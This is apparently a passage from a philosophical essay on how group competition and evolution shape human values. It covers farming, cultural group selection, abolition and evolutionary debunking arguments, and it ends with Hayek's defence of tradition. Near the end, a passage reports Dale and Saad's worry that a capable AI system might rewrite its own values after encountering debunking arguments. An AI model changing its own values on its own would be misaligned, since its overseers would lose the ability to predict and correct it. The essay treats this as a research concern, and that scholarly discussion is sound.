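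The trap on the lake changes what the farmers do but not what they value, since they all still want clean water. Competition changes values when the people who hold them die out or go out of business. Alexander imagines rats who live on an island with plenty of food and spend their spare time on art. Once the island is full, a sect that gives up art to look for food loses fewer members than the others. After enough generations, no rat makes art, and probably none misses it. People's values can also change within a lifetime. A factory owner who skips safety precautions to keep up with his rivals may come to think that the safety rules were always a little stricter than necessary.

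Critics think Alexander is too gloomy. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that niceness can triumph if we assume that people are 95 per cent selfish instead of 100 per cent. This might not be enough on Steve's lake. If Steve gave other farmers' profits a twentieth of the weight he gives his own, he would count the $999 his waste costs them as about $50, and he would still disconnect his filter to save $299. To keep it connected, he would have to give their profits about 30 per cent of the weight of his own. But the farmers could agree to fine anyone without a filter $300, and then none of them would need to be nice. Many real businesses also have enough slack to spend money on their principles without going bankrupt.

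Competition between groups can help here too. If lakes with fines earn more than lakes without them, other lakes may copy the fines. Fines stop working for the largest groups, because no higher authority can collect them. Alexander counts arms races among his traps for this reason. Every country would be better off if none had an army, but a country that disbanded its army alone might be invaded.

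### The spread of farming

Farming is the main historical example of a change in human life that competition caused and nobody chose. The evidence supports most of Assadi's account, in which farmers came to outnumber foragers but were less healthy.

The gain in numbers was probably large. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* links the shift to farming with a population boom. Even a population that grew by only 0.5 per cent a year would be almost 150 times as large after a thousand years, while a neighbouring population that only replaced itself would stay the same size. Farming populations may have grown partly because farmers had more children, as they tend to in recent small-scale societies. *Women’s subsistence strategies predict fertility across cultures, but context matters* found that women had about a third of a child more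 for each standard deviation increase in farming activity, although the link was weak in several of the populations that depended most on farming.

Most of the evidence that health declined with farming comes from skeletons. A review discussed in *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* found that people became shorter after the transition to farming in 14 separate analyses from Europe, Africa, Asia and the Americas. In South Asia, men's height fell by about 9 centimetres, according to *Ancient origins of low lean mass among South Asians*. Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016), in *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, measured 407 adult skeletons from Central and Southeast Europe and found that early farmers' growth was stunted and took 6,000 years to recover. According to *Evolution of Lactase Persistence*, the likely causes were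 a narrower diet, a greater risk of famine, and more exposure to infection in permanent settlements.

Height is an imperfect measure of health because it also depends on genes. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* used ancient DNA to estimate people's genetic height, meaning how tall they would have been based on their genes alone. Europe's foragers were genetically tall, and genetic height dropped sharply when farming arrived. One reason is that many of the farmers were newcomers. *Ancient genomics* describes a farmer who lived in Sweden about 5,000 years ago and was more closely related to southern Europeans than to three foragers who lived there around the same time. So some of what looks like malnutrition in Europe came from shorter people replacing taller ones. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics*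 reports that in many regions foragers and farmers differed less in health than the classic studies suggested. Early farmers were worse off in many places, but probably not everywhere.

The DNA evidence shows that in much of Europe, farmers moved in and outnumbered the foragers. What the foragers valued about their way of life became less common because they left fewer descendants, and nobody had to persuade them to give it up. If farming had spread only by imitation, every forager who took it up would have had some reason to prefer it.

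It is hard to say when anyone made a mistake in taking up farming. According to *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture*, people in some places grew slightly taller when they first farmed, and the long decline came later. The first people to plant crops may have chosen sensibly by their own standards, even though their descendants were worse off. By then there were too many people to go back to foraging. If a valley once fed 100 foragers and now feeds 1,000 farmers, going back would leave 900 without food.

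A band that foresaw all of this could have refused to farm, but it couldn't have stopped other bands from farming, and after a few centuries it would have had ten times as many neighbours. To stop farming from spreading, people would have needed to predict the result, agree on a ban with strangers across continents, and enforce it for thousands of years. They had no writing and no government that could do this.

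### Group extinction in New Guinea

Most customs don't give groups the enormous advantage that farming did. In *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995) used ethnographers' records from New Guinea to estimate how fast competition might spread a more ordinary custom. They calculated the percentage of groups that disappeared in each 25-year generation. Turchin reports their figures in *The New Guinea Puzzle*. Among the Mae Enga, a highland people, 18 per cent of clans disappeared per generation. Rates for other peoples ranged from 1.6 to 31.3 per cent, with a median of 16.7 per cent. Most members of a defeated clan usually survived and moved in with relatives in other clans.

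Soltis and colleagues estimated from these rates that a custom that helps groups survive would take 500 to 1,000 years, or 20 to 40 generations, to spread to most groups in a region. That is fast compared with the 464 generations that the disposition to worry about babies needed, but too slow to explain why a country's views on slavery or votes for women change within a century. Changes like these have to come from imitation, persuasion or force.

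Turchin thinks even these rates are misleading, although evidence of groups destroying each other would seem to support his view that war between societies was the main force behind the growth of large states. Mae Enga clans share a language and a way of life, so when one clan replaces another, little about the culture changes. New Guinea still has more than 1,000 languages, so whole cultures can't have died out there very often. Turchin contrasts the island's mountains and forests with the Eurasian steppe, where Iranian-speaking peoples and later Turkic and Mongol ones spread across thousands of kilometres of open grassland. If he is right, 500 years is too short an estimate for New Guinea and might be too long for the steppe.

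### Marriage rules and energy

Groups can also spread an institution that changes people's values as a side effect. Jonathan Schulz and colleagues (2019), including Henrich, argued in *The Church, Intensive Kinship, and Global Psychological Variation* that this happened in medieval Europe. From about 500, the Western Church, the ancestor of the Roman Catholic Church, increasingly banned marriage between relatives, at one point extending the ban to sixth cousins. Schulz's team thought this broke up clans that had married among themselves. People who could no longer count on a clan had to find partners, friends and business contacts among strangers.

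To test this, the team worked out how many centuries each country's population had spent under the Western Church, and compared this with 24 psychological measures, including surveys, experiments and the number of unpaid parking tickets that each country's United Nations diplomats had collected in New York. Populations with longer exposure had weaker kinship ties and were more individualistic, less conformist and more trusting of strangers. Since countries differ in many other ways, the team also compared 440 regions within 36 European countries, and children of immigrants who had grown up in the same country. They found broadly similar patterns.

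These comparisons make it less likely that something like national wealth explains the result, but the evidence is still correlational. The Church didn't choose its territory at random, and whatever made a region convert early could also have affected its values. The findings are also better evidence that institutions shape values than that competition between groups picked the institutions. Henrich argues separately, in his talk for Edge, that competition caused monogamy to spread. About 85 per cent of human societies have allowed men to have more than one wife, but he says monogamy reduces rivalry among men and so benefits the society as a whole.

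The Church case also complicates the idea of an unchosen value, because the value followed from a rule that people chose. The bishops banned cousin marriage on purpose, but there is little reason to think they were trying to make Europeans trust strangers.

In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), the historian Ian Morris makes the bolder claim that a society's values depend mostly on how much energy its members capture from food, fuel and other sources. By his estimates, people in the most developed parts of the West each used about 4,000 kilocalories a day at the end of the last ice age, 31,000 at the height of the Roman Empire and 230,000 in 2000. Foragers move often and can't store much, so anyone who hoards food or gives orders is a nuisance, and foragers value equality. Farming societies needed people to work the land for lords and kings, and came to approve of hierarchy, including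 the rule of men over women. Fossil-fuel societies need educated workers who can move between jobs, so they favour democracy and more equality between the sexes, and they tolerate less violence. In each period, societies with less useful values lost ground to the others.

Morris published his argument together with replies from four commentators. The classicist Richard Seaford pointed to ancient Athens, which lived by farming but became a democracy. This objection is fair, but Athenian democracy excluded women and slaves, so it only partly departs from Morris's pattern. The historian Jonathan Spence thought that such broad categories leave out what it was like to live in these societies. The novelist Margaret Atwood asked what would happen to modern values if the energy supply collapsed. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard objected that Morris fails to distinguish the values people hold from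 the values that are correct. A medieval peasant who thought that kings deserved obedience did not base that belief on obedience being good for the harvest.

The word "needed" is also a problem, because a farming society's landlords needed obedient peasants, but it is less clear that the peasants themselves needed to be obedient. Morris's theory works best as an account of broad averages across thousands of years. It explains much less about any particular society's values or whose interests they serve.

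### Whether anyone chose

Some researchers think that power within groups explains many rules better than competition between groups does. Glowacki (2017) helped develop the *self-interested enforcement* hypothesis, which holds that rules reflect how well the competing parties can enforce what they want. A rule that wives must obey their husbands might exist because husbands were able to impose it, whether or not obedient households made the tribe stronger. Rules that benefit everyone, such as those against theft, can arise in the same way, since nearly everybody wants to punish thieves. If this is right, many values that look unchosen were chosen by whoever had the power to enforce them.

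Fieldwork has also raised doubts about cultural group selection. Gomila reports in *Testing the cultural group selection hypothesis in Northern Ghana and Oaxaca* that evidence from these two regions, where many ethnic groups live close together, fails to support two of the theory's central predictions. Other critics argue that people treat strangers well because they are applying feelings that evolved in small bands. Defenders of the theory accept that kinship and reciprocity matter too, and they can't yet measure how much competition between groups contributed. The theory is most convincing for customs that plainly affect a group's size or strength, such as farming and the punishment of cowards, and much less certain for values in general.

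The abolition of slavery is the best-known case of people changing a value on purpose. In 1787 twelve men in London founded a committee to end the British slave trade. Within a few years hundreds of thousands of people had signed petitions or stopped buying slave-grown sugar. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and slavery itself in most of the empire in 1833, and paid the slave owners £20 million, about 40 per cent of the government's yearly spending. The navy also hunted slave ships off West Africa. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that the campaign against the trade cost Britain about 1.8 per cent of its national income a year for sixty years.

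In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), Eric Williams argued that Britain gave up slavery because its sugar colonies were in decline and it had little left to lose. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave economy was still growing when Parliament banned the trade. Most historians now side with Drescher on this point. If he is right, Britain gave up a profitable practice while competing fiercely with its neighbours, largely because enough of its people thought it was wrong, and remained the world's strongest power for most of the following century. In a multipolar trap, this should have badly weakened Britain against its rivals, so either the trap was weaker than it looked or Britain was rich enough to ignore it.

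Abolition spread by force as well as by argument. Brazil stopped importing slaves in 1850, after British warships entered its ports to seize slave ships. Slavery in the southern United States ended because the North won the Civil War. The reformers chose the value deliberately, but it spread as far and as fast as it did because the countries that adopted it had more ships and soldiers than those that resisted. The adopters owed much of that strength to earlier competition.

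Assadi gives other examples of deliberate decisions that have lasted, such as political constitutions and many features of the world religions, even though these don't seem to be what competition would favour most. Some have survived for a very long time, but abolition began less than 250 years ago. If the estimate from New Guinea is even roughly right, competition between groups would not yet have had time to reverse abolition, even if it weakened societies.

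## Whether an origin in selection discredits values

Learning where a belief came from can be a good reason to stop trusting it. A mother who would admire her son whatever he did should not put much weight on her opinion of him. Partiality toward one's own group may be suspect for the same reason, since selection would have spread it even if strangers mattered equally.

### The form of the argument

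The Oxford philosopher Guy Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives arguments of this kind a general form:

1. Some cause explains why a person holds a belief (the causal premise).
2. That cause does not track the truth (the epistemic premise).
3. So the person's belief is unjustified.

Roughly, a cause tracks the truth if it tends to lead people to a belief when the belief is true and away from it when it is false. Eyesight does this, unlike a coin flip. Selection made eyesight reliable, because an ancestor who failed to see a leopard was likely to be eaten. So the debunker has to argue that the way selection formed our values had no connection with whether they were correct, not just that selection formed them.

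We can put the second premise in terms of probability. Suppose 95 per cent of people would feel that their own group matters more, whether or not it really does. Then the fact that nearly everyone feels this is no evidence either way, just as a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is no evidence that the room is at 20 degrees. A belief debunked in this way might still be true.

The origin of a view matters less when a person has given reasons for it. Karl Marx may have had a painful skin disease that causes self-loathing, and some have suggested that his theory of alienation came from it. Kahane says it would be absurd to reject the theory on that ground, because readers can examine Marx's reasons for themselves. But someone who thinks that pain is bad, or that she owes more to her children than to strangers, usually can't derive this from anything more basic. She relies on intuition, and if the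 intuition is explained by a cause that doesn't track the truth, she may have no other support for her belief. Debunking therefore threatens people's most basic values more than the conclusions they draw from them.

Whether we can trust our values also doesn't depend much on which evolutionary explanation of them is true. Gould and Lewontin warned that a trait might be a by-product or an accident, but as Kahane points out, a value that arose by chance would have even less connection with the truth.

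### Street's dilemma

Sharon Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, aimed the argument at realism about every kind of value and reason for action, including moral ones. Her first premise is that selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. People in nearly every culture think that their own survival is worth promoting, that they owe more to their children than to strangers, and that someone who has helped them deserves help in return. They could in principle have thought the opposite, but creatures that treated an action's benefit to their survival as a reason against it would not have lived long.

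Street thinks selection acted on inclinations simpler than these judgements, like the pull a bird feels toward feeding its chicks, and that these inclinations influence the judgements people make once they can talk and reflect. She doesn't claim that people inherit the judgements themselves in their genes. If humans had evolved more like lions, women might feel no lasting grudge against a man who killed their children.

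Street asks realists what relation selection had to their independent truths about value, and argues that both possible answers are bad.

Suppose selection's influence on our values had no relation to the independent truths about value that the realist believes in. Selection would then have pushed our values much as wind and tides push a boat whose captain wants to reach Bermuda. The boat might get there, but only by luck. The realist would have to accept either that most of our value judgements are probably wrong or that they are right by an astonishing coincidence.

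Selection may instead have favoured ancestors who could recognise truths about value. Street calls this the *tracking account* and treats it as a scientific hypothesis. Her rival hypothesis, the *adaptive link account*, is that certain judgements spread because they led people to act in ways that left more descendants. A woman who judged that she should care for her baby tended to care for it, and the baby was more likely to live. This explanation doesn't require her judgement to be true, so it is simpler than the tracking account. It is also clearer, because we know that a creature that doesn't notice a fire gets burned, but nobody has explained what happens to a creature that doesn't notice an irreducible moral truth. The adaptive link account also explains why people so readily think that outsiders deserve worse treatment. On the tracking account, anyone who rejects this belief has to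 explain why selection favoured a false one.

In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) argues that the main objections to the tracking account are flawed. The account looks better if goodness is an ordinary natural property, in the way that water is H2O. If goodness were, say, whatever makes creatures healthy and secure, our ancestors could certainly have benefited from noticing it. Street replies that people can find out which natural property goodness is only by consulting their existing value judgements, which selection shaped, so the same doubt applies to whatever answer they reach. I think this reply works against attempts to prove that goodness is health and security, but it doesn't show that goodness is something else.

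The premise that evolution shaped our values is less secure than Street suggests. Kahane asks whether it covers all value judgements or only many of them. Values vary too much between cultures for evolution to explain all of them directly, and opinion about slavery changed much faster than genes could have. If evolution influenced some values more than others, we should lose confidence in each in proportion to that influence, rather than become sceptical of all values.

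Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, finds a gap even in the popular theory that the incest taboo expresses an evolved aversion to sex with people one grew up with. The taboo concerns siblings rather than childhood companions, and it applies to everyone, while the aversion concerns one's own conduct. Many people can't stand the taste of liver, for example, but no society has banned others from eating it. An evolved inclination therefore doesn't automatically explain a moral rule that resembles it.

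Street can concede some of this, because she says that her dilemma isn't essentially about Darwin. Any cause raises the same problem if it influenced enough of our values and explains them better than their truth does. Competition between groups is an obvious candidate. If the Turkana admire courage because their neighbours punish cowards and because groups of brave raiders win, the explanation doesn't depend on whether courage is admirable. So to rescue a value, realists need to show that its cause had something to do with the truth, not just that genes didn't produce it.

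### Joyce's version

Richard Joyce independently developed a similar argument in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006). His best-known illustration is a pill that causes a belief. In the version given in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad 2024), someone believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that she was given a pill designed to make her believe it. The belief could still be true, and one species does grow there, but she should stop relying on it until she has checked.

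Joyce thinks our evolutionary history is like the pill. Biologists can explain the moral sense without assuming that anything was actually right or wrong in the ancestral environment. He concludes that people have no grounds for holding their moral beliefs or for denying them.

Street finds general scepticism about value so implausible that she gives up realism to avoid it. Joyce accepts the scepticism but confines it to morality. He thinks that moral claims are about reasons that bind people whatever they want, while ordinary practical reasons depend on what people want and so survive the argument. On his view, people may have a practical reason to keep talking as if morality were true, because the fiction is useful. Kahane notes that someone could combine parts of both views and hold that all reasons are supposed to be independent of our attitudes, and that evolution discredits our beliefs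 about all of them. Nobody could then justifiably believe that there is a reason to do anything, including to keep up a useful fiction.

The comparison with the pill is imperfect, because the woman can check her beliefs about baobabs in a book whose author never took the pill, whereas nobody has a book about morality by an author who didn't evolve. This may make our situation worse than hers, but it also makes it harder to say what an uncontaminated view of morality would be and whether ours differs from it. Sinclair (2018), in *Belief pills and the possibility of moral epistemology*, argues that whether moral facts can help to explain moral judgements depends on what we may assume about moral truth. If we may assume that cruelty is wrong because it causes suffering, then someone who sees a cruel act make a child suffer sees part of what makes the act wrong, and her judgement isn't correct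 by accident. The debunker has to show that such assumptions are unreasonable without relying on a separate refutation of morality.

Joyce has since argued again, in *Morality: From Error to Fiction*, that moral intuitions are unreliable. Jaquet (2025), in *Some Concerns about Richard Joyce's Morality*, thinks Joyce's reasons don't hold up.

### Whether reflection can correct evolved leanings

Perhaps people can correct their evolved values by thinking about them. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* compares ethics with mathematics. An explanation of why competent mathematicians believe a theorem would be badly incomplete if it left out that they had followed the proof. If people sometimes recognise good moral reasons, a purely evolutionary explanation of moral beliefs may be incomplete in the same way.

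Street replies that people always test some of their values against others, so if selection contaminated all their values, it also contaminated the ones they use as tests. This seems right about agreement among values. Matching stories from two witnesses are good evidence unless both heard the story from the same person. Similarly, if selection gave people both loyalty to family and gratitude to friends, their fitting together well doesn't show that either is correct.

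But reflection doesn't have to start from mostly accurate beliefs. Most people's untrained beliefs about physics are poor, and human beings still worked out physics. Understanding stars didn't help our ancestors have more children, so astrophysics must have grown out of abilities that evolved for other purposes. Moral insight could have too, much as Ayala thinks the capacity for morality came from general intelligence. Street replies that grasping moral truths would take a specialised faculty, which is about as likely to arise by accident as an eye. I don't find this convincing, because general reasoning isn't specialised and it did produce astrophysics. A better reply is that astronomers can use observations to decide between conflicting theories, but when loyalty to one's village conflicts with concern for strangers, reflection can reveal the conflict without showing which of them to give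 up.

### Enoch's third factor

David Enoch (2010) offers realists a way to accept that selection formed our values and still explain why many of them are true. Suppose that survival is at least somewhat good. Since selection tends to make creatures value whatever helps them survive, they will then tend to value things that are good, even though the moral truths didn't cause their beliefs and their beliefs didn't make anything true. The goodness of survival is a third factor that connects the beliefs to the truths, much as a clockmaker can make two clocks agree by setting them to the same time, though neither clock affects the other.

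Critics, including Street, object that this begs the question, because selection would have led us to believe "survival is good" whether or not it was true. Similarly, the woman who took the pill can't reassure herself by reasoning that baobabs are native to Australia, that the pill made her believe so, and that the pill therefore produces true beliefs.

Enoch's defenders can answer that we defend eyesight in a similar way. We think eyesight is reliable because it helped our ancestors avoid predators, and we know about predators partly because people have seen them. If nobody may use a faculty to defend itself, nobody can defend anything, and morality is no worse off than biology.

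Darwin's bees are a good test of this defence. He suggested that if people had evolved under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried females would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers". A philosopher among these creatures could argue that the good of the hive is good, that selection made her kind value it, and that her kind is therefore good at recognising moral truths. Her argument is as strong as Enoch's. The defence of eyesight is different because eyes can fail tests, and sometimes do, as optical illusions show, while any species with evolved values could use Enoch's argument to conclude that its own values are reliable. So Enoch shows that realism is consistent with evolution, which is what he set out to do, but he doesn't give someone who already doubts her values much reason to stop.

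His third factor, that survival is somewhat good, also justifies very little. It doesn't settle whether a villager should feed her neighbour before a stranger, since the stranger's survival is good too.

### Whether debunking needs moral premises

Some philosophers argue that a debunker seems to need some idea of what the moral truth is to say that selection probably led us away from it, just as a captain needs to know roughly where Bermuda is to tell that the wind isn't taking him there. If she puts all her moral beliefs aside, she can't tell whether selection led us toward the truth or away from it. If she keeps a few, such as that pain is bad and that children's lives matter, then selection seems to have led us fairly close to the truth.

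The debunker can reply that you don't always need to know the right answer to know that someone has probably got it wrong. If I dial seven digits at random, I can be nearly certain that I haven't reached your phone, even if I don't know your number. Street reasons similarly when she says that the range of possible values is huge, and includes even the view that something's being purple is a reason to scream at it.

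But this works for phone numbers because each one is equally likely to be yours. To apply it to values, the debunker has to treat "scream at purple things" as no less likely to be true than "pain is bad", and few people would agree to that unless they had already stopped trusting their moral judgement. This objection seriously undermines Street's claim that most of our values would be off track. It does less damage to the weaker claim that our intuitions are no evidence for our values, because the stuck thermometer gives us no information about the temperature, whatever we believed before looking.

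A related objection is that selection also shaped our standards for forming beliefs, including the standard that we should distrust beliefs whose causes don't track the truth. If selection discredits whatever it shapes, the debunker can no longer rely on that standard, which is her second premise. She can probably answer this by pointing out that our ancestors needed accurate beliefs about predators and food, so there was some selection pressure for sound standards of evidence. This defence is harder to extend to abstract philosophical principles.

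### Giving up realism

Street concludes that we should abandon realism and keep most of our values. On the kind of *constructivism* she uses as an example, a value judgement is true for a person if they would still hold it after testing all their values against one another. Selection gave people their starting values, and truth depends on what those values support. On this view, it is no coincidence that selection made us think breaking a leg is bad and that it is bad. A man who thinks outsiders deserve worse treatment can still be wrong, if he would give up this belief after testing it against his other values.

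Pain is the hardest case for this view, because it seems bad whatever anyone thinks about it. Street considers two accounts of what pain is. If it is just a certain sensation, then a patient with a broken leg might take a drug that made him enjoy it, and it would be strange to insist that the sensation still gave him a reason to stop it. If pain has to be a sensation that the creature wants to be rid of, then its badness depends on an attitude. Some realists reply that they never denied this. They hold that truths about value are independent of what people *believe* about value, but they do not claim that a sensation would be bad for someone who liked it. If realism is compatible with badness depending on attitudes in this way, Street's argument about pain does not count against it.

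The drawback of her solution is that it makes moral truth depend on the values a person starts with. If the man's contempt for outsiders survived all his reflection, he would be making no mistake, and neither would a bee-like sister who killed her brothers. Many people will find this harder to believe than an unexplained coincidence. Still, the solution answers the original worry. Kahane says that debunking arguments presuppose objectivism, roughly what the other philosophers call realism, because a cause can't fail to track independent truths if there aren't any. An anti-realist can learn the whole history of in-group loyalty and stay loyal with a clear conscience. Dale and Saad point out that this protection has limits. The history could still matter to her if, knowing it, she would no longer want to be loyal. Anti-realism is also a theory that evolved minds find plausible, so someone could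 try to debunk it too.

### Singer and the badness of suffering

Peter Singer uses evolutionary explanations to discredit some moral intuitions but not others. Many people think it permissible to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but wrong to push someone in front of it to save the same five. Joshua Greene suggests that people evolved a strong reaction to close-up violence because such violence is ancient, and that indirect killing is too recent to provoke the same reaction. Singer sees no moral significance in whether a method of killing was available a million years ago.

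Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) extended this strategy to partiality in general. Selection easily explains why people favour themselves, their relatives and those who return favours, so intuitions that support this favouritism have no authority. But selection doesn't seem to explain *universal benevolence*, the principle that we have reason to promote the good of all sentient beings impartially. De Lazari-Radek and Singer conclude that people reach this principle by reasoning and that the argument against partiality doesn't discredit it.

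Kahane thinks the argument discredits more than they want it to. He imagines a man who spends all his time counting the blades of grass in his backyard. Someone tells the man that his backyard isn't special and that he should count all the grass in the world. If counting grass is pointless, this is no improvement. Similarly, if selection discredits the concern people have for their families, reasoning can extend that concern to everyone without adding any support for it. An egoist could use the same evidence to argue that we should care about nobody else, although selection also explains why people care about themselves.

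Universal benevolence also gives no definite guidance until someone specifies what is good for sentient beings. Singer's answer is mainly pleasure and the absence of suffering, and few attitudes have a more obvious evolutionary explanation than the dislike of suffering. In *Evolution and impartiality*, Kahane (2014) argues that either the argument against partiality fails or we must also give up the conviction that suffering is bad.

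Singer might say that we know pain is bad by feeling it, and don't need an intuition. This is plausible for one's own pain. But a woman with toothache learns from it only that her own pain is bad for her. She needs something more to conclude that a stranger's toothache gives her a reason to find him a dentist, and the sympathy that would normally lead her to that conclusion also evolved.

Cofnas disputes the claim that universal benevolence has no evolutionary explanation. He offers a possible explanation of how the belief arose, and argues that the evolutionary explanations of partiality are also only possible ones, so if they can debunk partiality, his can debunk impartiality. The Australian twin study also counts against the view that people become impartial by reasoning alone, since it suggests that whether Singer convinces someone depends partly on their genes. However, these genes might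 affect how people reason.

Kahane thinks that consistently removing the influence of evolution from ethics would leave a view closer to Nietzsche's than to Singer's, perhaps without even the belief that well-being matters. Singer's argument may still have some force against the trolley intuition, which is narrow and hard for many people to justify on reflection. But that force would come mostly from the lack of a justification rather than from the intuition's evolutionary origin.

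### Whether enforced rules could have tracked the truth

Street's critics need a process that connects evolution with moral truth, and Cofnas describes one. He draws on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's theory of *social selection*, in which majorities in early human bands enforced rules against troublemakers. Suppose a strong hunter keeps taking other people's meat, and the rest of the band drives him out. If bands keep doing this for thousands of generations, people who can restrain themselves leave more descendants, and humans evolve a conscience. Unlike ordinary natural selection, this process has a purpose, because the people enforcing the rules have a goal.

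Now suppose that some of these people worked out by reason that bullying really is wrong, and therefore made a rule against it. Their descendants would have evolved an intuition that bullying is wrong, and that intuition would trace back to knowledge. Street asks what happens to a creature that doesn't notice a moral truth, and the answer here is that its neighbours throw it out.

Cofnas thinks that this could have happened but probably didn't. People who didn't want a bully to take their meat had enough reason to make the rule whether or not they knew any moral truths, so moral truths aren't needed to explain it. The theory also leaves unexplained how the first rule-makers came to know that bullying was wrong.

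Cofnas makes a similar reply to Michael Huemer, who argues that societies have converged on liberal values because people have gradually discovered that these values are correct. According to Cofnas, many people support liberal values out of self-interest, and prosperous, peaceful societies make it easier to empathise with others. Self-interest doesn't explain British abolition very well, because many of the people who gave up slave-grown sugar had nothing to gain. Empathy explains it better, but empathy evolved too, and Cofnas thinks that beliefs based on it are open to the same debunking argument. Someone who already believes that slavery is wrong can reasonably see abolition as a discovery, but the history doesn't prove that there are moral truths to discover.

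### The standards of the chooser

Suppose a government decides to make its citizens impartial because partiality is only a product of evolution. Its planners need some reason to think impartiality is better. They might say it is fairer or would reduce suffering. But partner choice may explain why people care about fairness, and selection almost certainly explains why they dislike suffering. If an origin in selection discredits partiality, it also discredits the planners' reasons for replacing it.

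The planners might defend their standards in another way, for example by showing that they survive careful reflection. But the citizens' partiality might survive it too. On Street's own view, the planners' standards might be correct for the planners and still give the citizens no reason to accept them. To use debunking against a particular value, a planner has to show that selection distorted that value more than it distorted the standard she would judge it by. She may be able to show this in some cases, but not just by pointing out that the value evolved.

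Debunking also takes away one of the most natural arguments for inherited values, which is that nearly everyone has always held them. As Derek Parfit put it, if we would all have an attitude even if it were unjustified, the fact that we have it can't be a reason to think it justified.

Dale and Saad argue that anyone who wants to align a powerful AI system with an appropriate set of values has to address debunking arguments carefully, even if the arguments turn out to be unsound, because they affect how confident we should be in different moral views. A developer who has the system follow people's preferences would still have to decide whether to count preferences that rest on a discredited prejudice against outsiders, and what makes a procedure for combining preferences fair, when ideas about fairness have an evolutionary history too. If she instead tells the system to follow the true moral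 theory, her judgement that this is the right instruction is open to the same doubt.

Dale and Saad add that a capable system might come across debunking arguments and change its own values in response. A system that had correctly learned to reject prejudice against other species as a form of tribalism might go on to reject the importance of friends and family. They therefore want systems to err on the side of changing their values too little, because one bad change could be catastrophic, while people can correct a missed improvement later. They propose giving power to a parliament of AI systems with very different outlooks, which could act only when most or all of its members agreed.

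Their caution makes sense if the parliament starts with tolerable values. They admit that the proposal is much less appealing where inaction is dangerous, as when driving on a motorway. Inaction can also be unjust. If Britain in 1750 had needed near-unanimity to abandon an inherited practice, the slave owners in Parliament could have kept slavery going well past 1833.

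## Whether values that survived selection deserve deference

A value can lack warrant and still be worth keeping, as the villagers' famine custom may have been. Some defenders of inherited values think that whatever wins a competition is good because it won. Others claim only that long-lived customs contain useful knowledge that nobody can state, so anyone who drops them after a little reasoning will probably lose something.

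### Whether winning makes a value good

Herbert Spencer, the English philosopher who coined the phrase "survival of the fittest" in 1864, came close to saying that winning makes a thing good. In *The Data of Ethics* (1879) he equated good conduct with more evolved conduct, meaning conduct that does more to preserve the lives of a person, her children and her neighbours. He expected evolution to replace warlike societies with peaceful ones whose members would enjoy helping each other. Until then, he thought, governments shouldn't support the poor, because public relief kept alive people whom nature would otherwise weed out. (He accepted private charity.)

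Thomas Henry Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, replied in his 1893 Oxford lecture *Evolution and Ethics* that "fittest" only means best suited to the conditions, though it sounds like "best". If the northern hemisphere cooled enough, the fittest plants in England might be lichens and the microscopic algae that turn snow red. Huxley also pointed out that cruel impulses have as natural an origin as kind ones, so a thief follows nature as much as a philanthropist does. He concluded that societies make moral progress by resisting the struggle for existence, much as a gardener keeps out weeds that would otherwise take over.

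Huxley was right that the fittest need not be the best, but it doesn't follow that morality always has to work against selection. Selection produced parents' love for their children, and few moralists want to eliminate that love.

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore complained that Spencer never made clear whether "more evolved" means "better" or whether evolution just happens to lead to better things. Spencer would have to argue for the first claim if he meant it as a definition, and the second requires a separate account of what is better. He had such an account, since he also believed that pleasure is good and that more evolved conduct produces more of it. But then the conduct is good because of the pleasure, and we would have to check whether evolution increases pleasure. The history of farming suggests that it doesn't always, because farmers outnumbered foragers while often being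 shorter and sicker.

Biologists still call a species successful when it spreads, which makes Spencer's mistake easy to repeat. McShea (2023) argues in *Evolutionary Success* that calling anything a success requires some standard of value. A tennis player might be successful because she wins, is a good sport, or inspires others to take up the game. Similarly, a species that wipes out its competitors and ruins its surroundings may succeed at spreading, but most people would hesitate to call it a success.

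McShea allows that nature can be said, metaphorically, to "value" whatever evolution tends to produce. But evolution tends to produce many things, including larger bodies, more diversity and more complexity, and these can conflict if complex species are more likely to die out. The trends also depend on where one looks. Over the history of animals, the maximum number of cell types has risen, while the number of skull bones in vertebrates has fallen. Even if nature did value complexity, people could still value simplicity. McShea quotes the biologist Julian Huxley, Thomas Henry's grandson, who wrote in 1936 that people who want a purpose for humanity's future have to formulate it themselves.

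McShea goes further and says that success by one standard isn't relevant to success by another. This is right logically, but the two can still be correlated. Healthy people tend to have more children, and people like being healthy. So if a custom helped a group grow, that is some evidence that it kept the group's members alive, which they presumably wanted. A defender of tradition can give up Spencer's claim and rely on correlations like this one.

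### Hayek's argument for tradition

The economist Friedrich Hayek developed the best-known argument of this kind. He presented it in a lecture at the London School of Economics in 1978, *The Three Sources of Human Values* (1979), which he printed as the epilogue to *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, and expanded it in his last major work, *The Fatal Conceit* (1988). The lecture was a response to a book by G. E. Pugh, who recognised only two kinds of values, those that people are born with and those that they reach by rational thought. Hayek thought this left out the most important kind, which people learn from a tradition that nobody designed. His argument has roughly five steps:

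1. Many of the rules people live by, such as those about property, honesty and contracts, are neither instincts nor inventions. People learn them from others, mostly by imitation.
2. People first adopted these rules for unknown and perhaps accidental reasons. The rules spread because groups that followed them had more children and attracted more outsiders.
3. People who follow the rules usually don't understand what the rules do for them.
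4. Today's population is so large that it couldn't survive without these rules, because they allow people to use far more knowledge than any one mind could collect.
5. So a person who can't see the point of an inherited rule shouldn't conclude that it has none, and whoever wants to change the rule has the burden of proof.

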